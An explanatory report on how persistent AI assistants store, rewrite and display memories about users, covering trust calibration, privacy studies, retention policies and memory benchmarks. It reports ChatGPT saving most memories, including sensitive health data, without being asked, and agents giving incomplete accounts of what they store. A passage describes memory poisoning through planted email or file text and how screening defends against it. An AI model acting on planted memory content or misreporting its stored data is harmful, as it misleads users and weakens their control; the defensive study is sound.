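# Trust and interface design for AI assistants that learn over time

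## What a persistent assistant learns, and what well-placed trust means

A persistent assistant is an AI assistant that carries information about its user from one session to later ones, as ChatGPT and Claude do. For example, if a user mentions a shellfish allergy, the assistant might suggest a paella without prawns two months later. Such an assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a reply to whatever text it receives (its prompt). The model on its own starts every conversation from the same point, so the software around it provides continuity by storing information about the user and giving it to the model again later.

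An assistant can change a good deal over months of use. Its stored information grows, and the company may replace the model with a newer one. Users cannot see either change directly, so they depend on the interface (the settings pages, notices, labels and buttons) to find out what the assistant has stored, inferred and changed, and to correct what is wrong. They also have to decide whether to accept, check or discard each answer.

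### Where the learning sits

When an assistant has "learned" something about a person, the information may be held as text in a memory store, in a profile inferred from the person's behaviour, or in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Who can read the information and who can change it depend largely on where it is held.

A memory store is the text or records about a user that software keeps outside the model and can put into its prompt. A single entry, or saved memory, might read "is allergic to shellfish". According to Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, deployed systems mostly handle personal facts this way, with a memory file in ordinary language or an index that the software searches for each request. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes such memory as discrete units that can be accessed and modified individually. The company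 that runs the store can read and change an entry, and so can the user if the interface has a page for it. ChatGPT users can view, correct and delete saved memories, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

An inferred profile is less straightforward, because the user never stated what is in it. *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026), a proposed design for assistant memory, uses the example of an invented engineer called Sarah, who gives a thumbs-down to an oversimplified explanation and regularly skips introductions to get to the code. Software that later reviews her sessions may conclude that she prefers technical depth. But as Piskala points out, she may skip introductions only because she is short of time. The conclusion can be wrong even if every observation in the record is accurate. Everyday products already make simpler inferences. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*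 describes a user who once said they like Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when they ask what to have for lunch, although they never asked it to save anything.

Whether users can read an inferred profile depends on its form. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) favours a written profile because users can inspect what the system inferred, spot outdated entries and edit them. Latent memory, which stores the same information as internal numerical states of the model, gives users little to read, and *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) calls it difficult to inspect, edit or trace back to anything in a conversation. ChatGPT's memory summary, a readable profile that the system keeps rewriting, falls somewhere between the two. Users can enter corrections in it, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details, including some from sources that the page does not display individually.

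All users of a model normally share the same weights, and ordinary conversation does not change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that a company freezes a frontier model's weights when it deploys the model, so praising a reply in a chat has no effect on them. Personal material can still reach later weights, though more slowly. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A user can switch the setting off, but cannot find a sentence about themselves in the weights and edit it. Only the company can change the weights, and *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, judges that memory stored in weights is often less transparent and harder to edit safely, even for the company.

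Li measured one reason for this. Li wrote individual users' facts into a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that modifies a model's weights, and then tested the model on unrelated text. Averaged over 20 users, the error in predicting that text more than tripled. An adapter acts on every input, so an adjustment that helps the model name one person's cardiologist also affects its predictions about other things. The damage to reasoning was much less visible in stronger models that had already learned to follow instructions. Li's alternative writes each fact into a lookup table inside the model, where it takes effect only after particular trigger words. This left predictions on unrelated text almost unchanged. Weights therefore need not be completely opaque, but the method requires a model with such a table built in, and the largest one Li tested was small, at 1.22 billion parameters.

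### One fact, four operations

Developers have not agreed on terms for what software does with a memory store. *Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model six tools: add, update, delete, retrieve, summary and filter. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, uses four operations: retain, recall, consolidate and delete. The allergy example can show what each does.

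In March, a user planning a dinner writes that shellfish gives her hives. *Retain* adds this to the store. The software may extract the fact, put it in a standard form ("is allergic to shellfish"), check whether the store already has it, and save it, preferably with its provenance, a record of its source and date. Systems differ in how much they rewrite. Mem0 condenses messages into short facts, while MilaMem, a prototype by Goel and colleagues, keeps each message as the user wrote it.

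*Recall* selects stored information and gives it to the model for the current request. In May the user asks for a paella recipe. Her question does not contain the word "shellfish", so a search that only matches words could miss the entry about shellfish. A search that compares meanings is more likely to find it.

In July she reports that an allergist tested her and found that only crustaceans are a problem, so mussels are fine. The store now has two conflicting entries. *Consolidate* merges duplicates and resolves contradictions in stored material. In MilaMem, a language model compares similar entries and can mark the older one as superseded. Consolidation can run with no user present, so a careless merge into "can eat shellfish" might go unnoticed until the next meal with shellfish.

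Finally, *delete* removes or invalidates the information when she asks the assistant to forget her allergy. The difference matters because invalidated information can remain stored. MilaMem, for example, hides the matching entries from search but keeps them in a raw log. Even when she deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT, the chat in which she first mentioned the allergy remains.

Recall ends with text going into a prompt. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest design as a formula. If *M* is the set of a user's stored entries and *q* is the new query, the prompt is

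*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where the two bars mean that the software joins the pieces of text end to end. The entries usually go in as a list, within the standing instructions that precede the user's question. Suppose the store holds "is allergic to crustaceans", "lives in Leeds" and "prefers short answers", and the query is "What should I cook on Friday?" The model receives all four lines, and its reply depends on all of them. Pulipaka and colleagues report that many deployed systems work like this. Others are more selective: OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response.

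In the simplest design, every prompt includes every entry in *M*, so the allergy is in the prompt even when the user asks about her mortgage. Deleting an entry from *M* removes it from the next prompt. A model update, meaning a change to the model or its instructions that alters behaviour for many users, can leave *M* unchanged. The same entries and question may then produce a different answer, while the page listing the user's memories looks the same.

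HEAMS, a benchmark built by researchers at the Quebec institute Mila and at Mozilla, aims to compare memory systems on equal terms. Within each test, it runs six of them with the same agent, model and instructions, so differences in the results should come from the memory. Two of the six are baselines, one with no memory and one that places the most recent history in the prompt. The benchmark reports performance, efficiency, privacy, security and user control separately, because a system that stored nothing would protect privacy well but be useless. An optional layer applies a user's retention policy, which says what the system may store, and recall policy, which says when it may use what it has stored. Goel and colleagues found that a system can perform well and still score poorly on privacy, security and user control. They ran each configuration once, and only in chat settings.

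### Trust, reliance and mental models

Research on trust in machines long predates chat assistants and first dealt with autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, which with an assistant means whether the user accepts, checks or rejects its output.

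Lee and See place trust in the middle of a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The user's mental model belongs at the start, because it consists of working beliefs about what the assistant knows, does well and gets wrong. The woman with the allergy believes that the assistant has it on file. She therefore trusts its recipes, intends to cook from one without reading the ingredients closely, and does so. If a bad merge has altered the entry, her mistake began with that belief, which an interface could have corrected by showing her the entry.

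People's trust in a system can also differ from their reliance on it. They may trust a system but have no time to use it, or rely on one they do not much trust because a deadline is close. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They treat overreliance as an action, which a wish to save time or effort can encourage. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

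Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do, so calibrated trust in an assistant matches how reliable it is on the task at hand. When trust exceeds capability, Lee and See call this overtrust, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

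The words "on the task at hand" are necessary. Suppose an assistant gets equal numbers of questions about recipes and drug interactions, and is right 95% of the time about recipes and 65% of the time about drug interactions. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but that estimate is too low for recipes and too high for drug interactions. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity. They also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in capability and not just a long-run average. Temporal specificity is probably harder to achieve than functional specificity for an assistant whose memory and model both change.

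### Counting good and bad reliance

Whether it was sensible to rely on an answer depends on whether the answer was right. In the simplest scheme, accepting a wrong answer is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls this the traditional view. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts 90 of the answers.

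| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. This user accepts nearly all the correct answers but also most of the wrong ones, which can't be seen from the 90% acceptance rate. Anyone who accepts 90 answers when only 80 are right must accept at least 10 wrong ones and could accept all 20, so the same rate is compatible with overreliance anywhere from 50% to 100%. Raees and Papangelis have the same objection to the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which user and system agree. That fraction is easy to collect, however, because nobody has to establish which answers were correct.

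Published percentages need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%. The overreliance figure covers only cases in which people had the right answer first and the AI then misled them. This kind of measure requires people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It shows better than the table above whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it fits everyday use poorly, since people often ask an assistant because they have no answer yet.

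If the assistant's accuracy then falls to 60 in 100 while the user's habits stay the same, she still accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, or 57 right and 28 wrong. Her rates of overreliance and underreliance are unchanged, and her acceptance rate falls only from 90% to 85%. But she accepts twice as many wrong answers as before, and the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 84% to 67%.

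Even this calculation is lenient, because it assumes that she catches the new errors as often as the old ones. If she instead accepts nine answers in ten out of habit, at least 30 of the 90 she accepts must be wrong, and overreliance is at least 75%. A study that tested her only once, before the fall, would miss this. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance separately for each interaction, and that how it develops over time remains under-explored.

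## How memories are written and who decides

An interface can show or correct a memory only after the *retain* operation has written it. The user may ask for the write, the model may make it unasked during a chat, or a background process may make it later while rewriting a profile of the user. ChatGPT has used all three methods since 2024.

### From a notebook to a profile

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI announced in February 2024, gave the model a tool called "bio". *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) reproduces the instruction that came with it. To save something, the model writes a message addressed to the tool, and the software puts the text into the prompts of later conversations. If the woman with the allergy types "Remember that shellfish gives me hives", she decides to create an entry, but the model words it. It could write "Gets hives from shellfish"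 or "has a severe shellfish allergy", which might lead to quite different advice.

The model could also write entries that nobody had requested. OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, compared the first version to a notebook in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). But after the Axios reporter asked for one vegetarian meal plan without lentils, ChatGPT kept a lasting memory that the reporter did not care for lentils.

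OpenAI's help pages differ on how saved memories are created. One page describes them as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The main page on memory also includes details that ChatGPT saves as "useful context". Someone who read only the first page would expect their list of saved memories to contain only details they had asked ChatGPT to remember.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which reads past chats in the background and works out what ChatGPT should remember. At first this supplemented saved memories, but in June 2026 OpenAI released a version it considered good enough to serve as the whole memory system. OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*, gives the reasons for the change. ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries also went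 stale. A user who had mentioned being in Singapore might ask for a takeaway weeks later, at home in California, and get a list of places in Singapore. Entries could also contradict one another. An OpenAI FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* gives the example of a user with both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle" on file.

Dreaming deals with these problems by rewriting memories. After a trip, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without any action by the user. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaces the earlier list of separate facts. Users see a summary of the profile on a settings page.

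OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers used facts about the user correctly, followed the user's preferences and allowed for the passage of time. The Decoder reports that the score for facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The score for time-sensitive answers rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, which means about a quarter were still wrong. OpenAI designed the tests itself, and they score the answers rather than the profile behind them. A profile that helps ChatGPT choose the right restaurant could still contain things the user would rather it had not kept.

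Rewriting in the background also makes it harder for users to tell when a write happens. A saved memory has a date and usually a message that prompted it, whereas a sentence in a profile may draw on a dozen chats and may change at the next rewrite. OpenAI explains on its help page how to review and correct the profile, but does not describe notifying users when it changes or asking for their approval beforehand. Chats held while memory is off stay in the user's history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches memory on again. A temporary chat does not create or update memories, but if the user later saves it, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT may use. Where the option is available, users can go back to the older list of saved memories.

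Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, describes such a profile as an account of the user that the user did not write. One example is a tool Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants into Gemini. Google's demonstration shows a pasted block of text that a system compiled from remarks across months of chats. In Gaertner's view, such a log contains more of a system's interpretations than of what people said. Importing it could make mistakes harder to find, because one assistant's wrong guess would reach the next as a plain statement, probably without the conversation it came from.

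### What ChatGPT had saved, and at whose request

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users had asked ChatGPT to save the memories it kept. The data came from 80 users, most of them in Europe and the rest mainly in the United States. Participants donated their ChatGPT histories, which they obtained under the GDPR, the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Each had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days.

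The histories record each use of the bio tool, so the researchers could pair every entry with the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each. To identify requests, they searched the users' messages for trigger words such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT initiated the other 96% of entries.

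A search for trigger words will miss some requests. A user who writes "Keep in mind that I don't eat pork" is asking for a memory without using any of the listed words. A user might also have made the request a few messages before the model acted on it. Language is a bigger concern, since the listed words are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. If the search used only English words, it would have missed an Italian who wrote "ricorda che". The search can also pick up messages that aren't memory requests, because "store" and "save" appear in messages about shopping and money.

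The main finding would hold even if requests were substantially undercounted. If the true number were five times as high, at 420, ChatGPT would still have written about 80% of the entries without being asked. This figure does not measure how many of these entries were unwelcome, since people may be glad of a memory they never thought to request.

Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries' contents. By this classification, 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. The law gives extra protection to special categories such as health and religion, and 7% of entries contained such data. Among participants, 54% had at least one of these entries, and 35% had health information on file. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Seven percent of the 2,050 entries is about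 144, so even if all 84 detected requests had concerned special-category data, dozens of these entries would have been saved without a detected request.

These percentages are approximate. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other about personal data 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The legal definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a lawyer might well put the share above 28%.

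The researchers found psychological content, such as the user's emotions, beliefs, intentions or desires, in 52% of entries. Some entries were intimate: one recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. But desires were by far the most common type, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, and the researchers counted ordinary preferences and goals as desires. Agreement between the researchers and GPT-4o was much higher here, at 93%.

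The study's most reassuring result is that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared somewhere in the user's full history, a sign that entries were grounded in what users had said. The overlap was 63% with all the user's messages in the same conversation and 47% with the triggering message alone. For this measure, the full history included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, so part of the 84% may reflect ChatGPT repeating its own wording. Dash and colleagues note that old memories may influence new ones, in which case a mistaken entry could make later mistakes look well supported.

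Overlap is also a poor measure of meaning, since "likes shellfish" and "no longer likes shellfish" share most of their words. A second test is more informative because GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Some of the low ratings were probably too harsh, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded. If all the ratings were correct, the 9% of entries with weak or no support would come to about 185, or nearly three for each person with any entries.

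The study covers entries written with the bio tool and predates the June 2026 version of dreaming. Its method requires a message to pair with each entry, so it would not transfer easily to a profile that draws on many chats at once.

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that uses openly available language models to predict what ChatGPT might save from a draft message. It warns the user if this looks sensitive and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a small test with about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that 94% to 100% of the new wordings revealed less about the user, depending on how the researchers had prepared the model. Two of the researchers judged ChatGPT's replies still useful in 87% to 91% of cases. The tool does not change ChatGPT's own rules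 for saving, and it works only if the personal detail is unnecessary, which would not be true for someone who needs a recipe without shellfish.

### Deciding before anything is stored

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means recall by searching a store. Participants wanted to give explicit consent when the system creates a memory, to limit what the system could use it for, and to have a say over information the system had inferred about them.

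Many participants did not know when the system created a memory. Some believed a memory lasted only as long as the chat window, and others believed their chats went straight into the model's training data. Several said they had no idea how it worked, and one, an AI researcher, had never used the feature. A person who thinks closing the window erases everything has no reason to say "don't remember this" or to open a temporary chat. Other participants protected themselves by withholding or disguising details, or by not using memory at all. The sample was small and young, so the interviews are better evidence of what people believe than of how common each belief is.

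Asking for approval before every save would let participants give consent, as they wanted, but it could become tiresome. The 2,050 entries that Dash and colleagues studied came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every 11 messages. At that rate, users might soon start approving entries without reading them. A compromise is to ask only about topics the user has chosen in advance, such as health or family. Goel and colleagues say a memory system should do this, but their benchmark, HEAMS, does not yet test it.

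A retention policy avoids the interruptions because the user sets a rule once and the software applies it to every later entry. In HEAMS, the user can write the rule in ordinary language, such as "Do not retain the user's health information". A language model compares each incoming entry with the rule, and the software then stores or drops the whole entry. Under this rule, it would drop an entry about a medication schedule, and if the entry also mentioned a train time, that would be lost too. Goel and colleagues suggest that later versions could remove only the prohibited part.

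To test retention policies, researchers wrote 96 sentences, each stating one fact from one of twelve categories. They tried every sentence under twelve policies, each of which prohibited one category. Each fact was prohibited once and permitted eleven times, giving 96 prohibited cases and 1,056 permitted ones. A system that avoided anything that looked sensitive would do badly on this test, because even a health fact is permitted under eleven of the twelve policies. The researchers then searched the memory store for each fact and counted how many came back.

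| Facts recalled from MilaMem | Without a retention policy | With a retention policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited facts (96) | at most 100% | at most 15.63% (15 facts) |
| Permitted facts (1,056) | 100% | 84.47% (892 facts) |

The figures for prohibited facts are upper bounds. The policy kept at least 81 of the 96 prohibited facts from coming back, but 164 permitted facts were lost as well. Users may find this second kind of error harder to notice, because an unwanted entry can turn up in a list of memories, while a missing one goes unseen until the assistant makes an unsuitable suggestion. An interface could help by listing what a policy had recently blocked, although that list would also be a record of things the user did not want kept. Goel and colleagues tested the policies only on MilaMem, their own prototype, and with sentences much tidier than real messages. None of the other memory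 systems in the benchmark offered any way to restrict what it stored.

Someone still has to decide what the rules should prohibit. Under OpenAI's policy of not saving sensitive details unless asked, the company decides which details count as sensitive. Legal categories are an obvious place to start, but they don't fully match what users want. For example, a shellfish allergy is health information, but most people with one would want a cooking assistant to remember it.

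For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people in the United States to describe times when they had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. From 179 such incidents, they derived 15 categories of information that users want kept out of memory. Some, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatized or taboo activities, go beyond the usual legal lists. The study recruited only people with an incident to report, so it cannot show how common such wishes are among users in general.

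Xu and colleagues argue that information's usefulness in a conversation is not in itself a reason to keep it. A person may have to describe a breakup to get advice about it, but not want it to come up when she later asks for a film recommendation. Existing controls handle this poorly. A temporary chat helps only if she chose it before she started typing, and she has to find a saved memory before she can delete it.

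Their alternative, a system called FENCE, lets users choose categories from the list as standing rules. When FENCE detects a protected disclosure, the assistant can still use the information in the current chat, but nothing from that conversation enters memory unless the user makes an exception. This rule is blunter than the one in HEAMS, which drops single entries. If the woman with the allergy mentioned it in a long chat about her breakup, FENCE could keep the allergy out of memory as well.

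In a short trial, 15 people did the same task with FENCE and with ordinary after-the-fact management of memories. They found FENCE easier to use and more trustworthy, and said they had a clearer idea of what the system would remember and why. These are only users' impressions, and their feeling of control is justified only if the detector usually works. In the HEAMS results, up to 15 of 96 prohibited facts still came through, which suggests that users will sometimes need to check that such rules worked.

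### Who wrote the entry

Most of the entries discussed so far came from something the user said, but an assistant may also take in text by other people. According to OpenAI, the sources for ChatGPT's memory can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, and Dash and colleagues found saved memories that seemed to come from uploaded files. This allows memory poisoning, the planting of false or hostile content in an assistant's memory so that it affects later answers. A poisoned entry can do harm long after the conversation that introduced it, when the user has no reason to connect the harm to that conversation.

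Goel and colleagues measured how well screening protects against this. They placed 360 poisoned entries of six types in MilaMem's memory and checked whether the assistant's later answers followed them. Without screening, the assistant resisted 40% of the attacks. When a language model examined each entry before storage and blocked suspicious-looking ones, resistance rose to 85%, though it was only 68% for the most difficult type. Screening entries at recall instead gave 82% resistance. The test started with the poisoned text already being written to memory, so it does not measure how often an assistant would save such text in ordinary use.

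Screening of this kind mainly checks an entry's content. But Goel and colleagues define malicious content partly by its origin, as coming from a source that has no authority over the memory. "Prefers to book with Northway Travel" may be a legitimate entry if the user said it, but a planted advertisement if it came from an email. The memory store therefore needs to record the source of each entry. A label could distinguish entries the user requested, entries the model inferred from the user's own messages, and entries that came from a document or another person. The software could then treat outside text more cautiously, for instance by asking for approval before saving it, and users could review the entries they had not written.

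Labels of this kind are easier to attach to single entries than to a profile that the system keeps rewriting. If one sentence in the profile combines a remark by the user, a guess by the model and a line from an email, a reader cannot tell which part came from which source. Rewriting can also make planted content look more trustworthy by merging it into a summary of things the user actually said. Goel and colleagues say that memory systems should guard against this risk, but HEAMS does not test for it yet.

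## Showing users what is stored

An assistant's settings may show users what it has stored as a list of entries or a written summary, and users can also ask the assistant directly. The woman with the shellfish allergy might find "is allergic to crustaceans" as one line among forty, as half a sentence in a paragraph about food, or in a reply to the question "What do you know about my diet?" These displays differ in what they leave out and how much reading they require, so she is more likely to notice a mistake in some than in others.

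### Memories as objects on the screen

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and colleagues, 2023), an early research design, set a demanding standard by aiming to show users exactly what the model receives. Its chat interface turns each piece of remembered conversation into an object on a canvas. Users can add, edit or delete objects and drag them into a different order. They can also hide an object, which greys it out and keeps it from the model until they show it again. In the simple design where the prompt is *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], the screen shows *M*.

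Memory Sandbox was designed to help users repair conversations that had gone wrong. An assistant may lose an early part of a long chat or get distracted by an irrelevant part, and the user cannot see which has happened. The system dealt mainly with the memory of the current chat, but users could also drag a memory from one conversation into another, which gave memories a limited form of persistence.

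Users could also have the model condense several selected objects into a summary, then click on it to check it against the original text. Huang and colleagues showed that such an interface can be built, but they left user studies to future work, so they did not test whether it helps people understand their assistant better. Months of conversations would also fill a canvas quickly, and the companies behind the main assistants have chosen simpler displays.

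### What each display leaves out

A list gives every saved memory its own line, usually in the words that the model will later receive. A wrong entry is fairly easy to spot, and the user can correct it without changing the others. But the list takes longer to read as it grows. Dash and colleagues found about one entry for every 11 messages. At that rate, someone who sends 20 messages a day would gain more than 600 entries in a year, or more than 6,000 words if each entry had ten. Checking only the memories they asked the assistant to save wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT wrote most of the entries in that study without being asked.

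Even a complete list can give a false impression if the assistant has other sources. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes the April 2025 upgrade, after which ChatGPT drew on past chats as well as saved memories. A user could read every saved memory and still not know everything that might shape a reply. A list also doesn't show what a model could conclude from several entries together. For example, the ordinary entries "Has stopped drinking coffee", "is looking for a bigger flat" and "asked about parental leave" together suggest a pregnancy.

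A summary is quicker to read and can make such connections visible. But a model decides what to include, so if the allergy is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the assistant never stored it or the model left it out of the summary. A summary may also be accurate but too vague to check. "Has some dietary restrictions" would be true of the woman with the allergy, but she could not tell from it whether the assistant has stored the fact that she can eat mussels.

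Asking the assistant what it has stored takes the least effort, since users do not have to find a page and can make the question as narrow as they like. But a user who does not suspect that the assistant has stored health information, for example, is unlikely to ask about it. The answer also depends on recall and text generation, the same processes the user may be trying to check, and an incomplete answer can read as smoothly as a complete one.

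### The memory pages of three assistants

ChatGPT originally listed its saved notes in the settings, where users could view them and delete them one by one (Willison, 2024). It now uses a memory summary, though OpenAI still offers some users the list as an alternative. On some plans and platforms, they can search and sort the list and see earlier versions of it.

OpenAI says the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", but OpenAI does not explain on the page what makes a detail unsuitable. If the word covers sensitive subjects, the summary would leave out some of the things users most want to check. OpenAI also says users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers.

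Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from one summary of all its memories to separate topics. Users could view and edit the summary, which the system rewrote every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves topics during a chat, and the settings page lists everything it remembers under "Topics", where users can open, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files. A file can presumably hold several related facts, so this list should grow more slowly than one with a line for every fact, while still letting users read the stored text itself.

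"Everything Claude remembers" covers less than it might seem to. On paid plans, Claude can also search a user's past chats, and each project has its own separate memory. The woman with the allergy might find no topic about food and still get a recipe that accounts for the allergy, because Claude found the old conversation. The search appears in the chat as it happens, so she may be able to work out where the information came from. But she could not have learned from the list of topics alone that Claude had access to it.

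Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can save a list of their own instructions and facts, such as "Remember that I don't own a car". Memory summary, which Google began to roll out alongside this list in November 2026, also covers what Gemini has learned about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the text and look through a history of changes. The history is valuable because software rewrites the profile, and a user who remembers reading something different last month would otherwise have no way to confirm it.

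The page can contain things the user never typed into a chat. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found that Gemini also takes information from connected apps. Ellis had told Gemini about owning two cats in a conversation in Afrikaans, and the summary recorded this in English. The translation is harmless here, but it means the user is not reading their own words. Someone with weak English might also struggle to check the page.

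Google's support page limits Memory summary to adults in the United States who use English and pay for a Google AI plan, although Keverenge and Ellis could both open it in a browser from outside the country on free accounts. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* mentions the summary in its answer to people who want inaccurate personal data corrected under laws such as the GDPR, but adds that access depends on eligibility. Under the official limits, Europeans covered by the GDPR would have to send Google a request instead.

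### Asking the assistant what it knows

Ellis also tried asking Gemini directly what it remembered, and found the answers inconsistent and often incomplete. The HEAMS benchmark includes a larger test of the same approach. Goel and colleagues built 320 scenarios from existing long conversations. In each one, they loaded a memory system with a few entries on some topic and usually one or two unrelated ones. They then gave an agent access to that memory, instructed it to search the memory before answering, and asked it a question about the contents.

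There were six kinds of questions. In 80 scenarios the user asked what the memory held on a subject, and in another 80 the agent had to separate current information from older or conflicting entries. The other four tasks had 40 scenarios each: listing all relevant entries, giving details such as dates, naming the source of a fact, and admitting that the memory had nothing on the subject.

A second language model, the judge, scored each answer on between one and four criteria. One criterion fitted the type of question, and the others covered completeness, correct attribution and the exclusion of unrelated material where these applied. Each criterion earned 1 for full compliance, 0.5 for partial compliance or 0 for failure. The overall score is

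*T* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*K*ᵢ) Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ

where *N* is the 320 scenarios, *K*ᵢ is the number of criteria in scenario *i*, and *s*ᵢₖ is the score on criterion *k*. In other words, the researchers averaged the scores within each scenario and then averaged across scenarios. Suppose an answer leaves out one of several relevant memories. It might get 0.5 for answering the question, 0.5 for completeness and 1 for excluding unrelated material, which averages 0.67. The table therefore also shows how often an answer met every criterion in full, and how often the agent fully answered a plain question about what was stored.

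| Memory system | Average score | Every criterion met | Plain questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history placed in the prompt | 84.00% | 58.44% | 36.25% |
| MilaMem | 82.58% | 51.56% | 37.50% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.61% | 54.38% | 37.50% |
| Mem0 | 80.66% | 49.06% | 40.00% |
| Letta | 65.90% | 34.69% | 33.75% |
| No memory (control) | 35.21% | 15.62% | 1.25% |

The averages, from 65.90% to 84.00%, overstate how dependable asking the agent was. An agent with no memory scored 35.21%, mostly because it correctly reported having nothing when nothing matched, and because it had little unrelated material to reveal. The last column is closest to what an ordinary user would ask, and even the best system gave a full answer there only 40% of the time. Agents did much better at naming the source of a stored fact. The four strongest systems passed that criterion in at least 97.5% of cases,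 perhaps because the entries came with source labels.

The scores do not show why an answer fell short. An entry about an allergy could be missing from the answer because the system dropped or distorted it while storing it, because the search did not find it, or because the model had it in the prompt but did not mention it. The judge compared the final answer with the entries that the researchers had originally supplied, and nobody checked what was still in the store, so failed recall and failed reporting look the same. The difference matters to the user because an entry that the assistant merely failed to mention can still affect her next recipe, unlike one that is gone.

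The simplest system keeps entries word for word and puts the most recent ones in the prompt. A scenario usually had no more than about a dozen entries, so little should have been lost in storage or search. Yet the system met every criterion in only 58% of scenarios. Incomplete reporting probably explains a good part of the shortfall, though the agent may sometimes have searched poorly, and the judge may have been too strict. Goel and colleagues had not compared the judge's scores with human ratings.

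Real memory stores could well be harder to report on. In the study by Dash and colleagues, the ChatGPT users with saved memories had about 32 entries each, and some entries in HEAMS carried labels that may have helped the agent pick out the relevant ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that people need an interface where they can view their memories directly, without relying on the agent's account.

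### What people make of what they find

In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds about the assistant's memory. Most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them, a reaction the researchers call a negative expectancy violation. Participants wanted memory to be more visible and easier to access and control.

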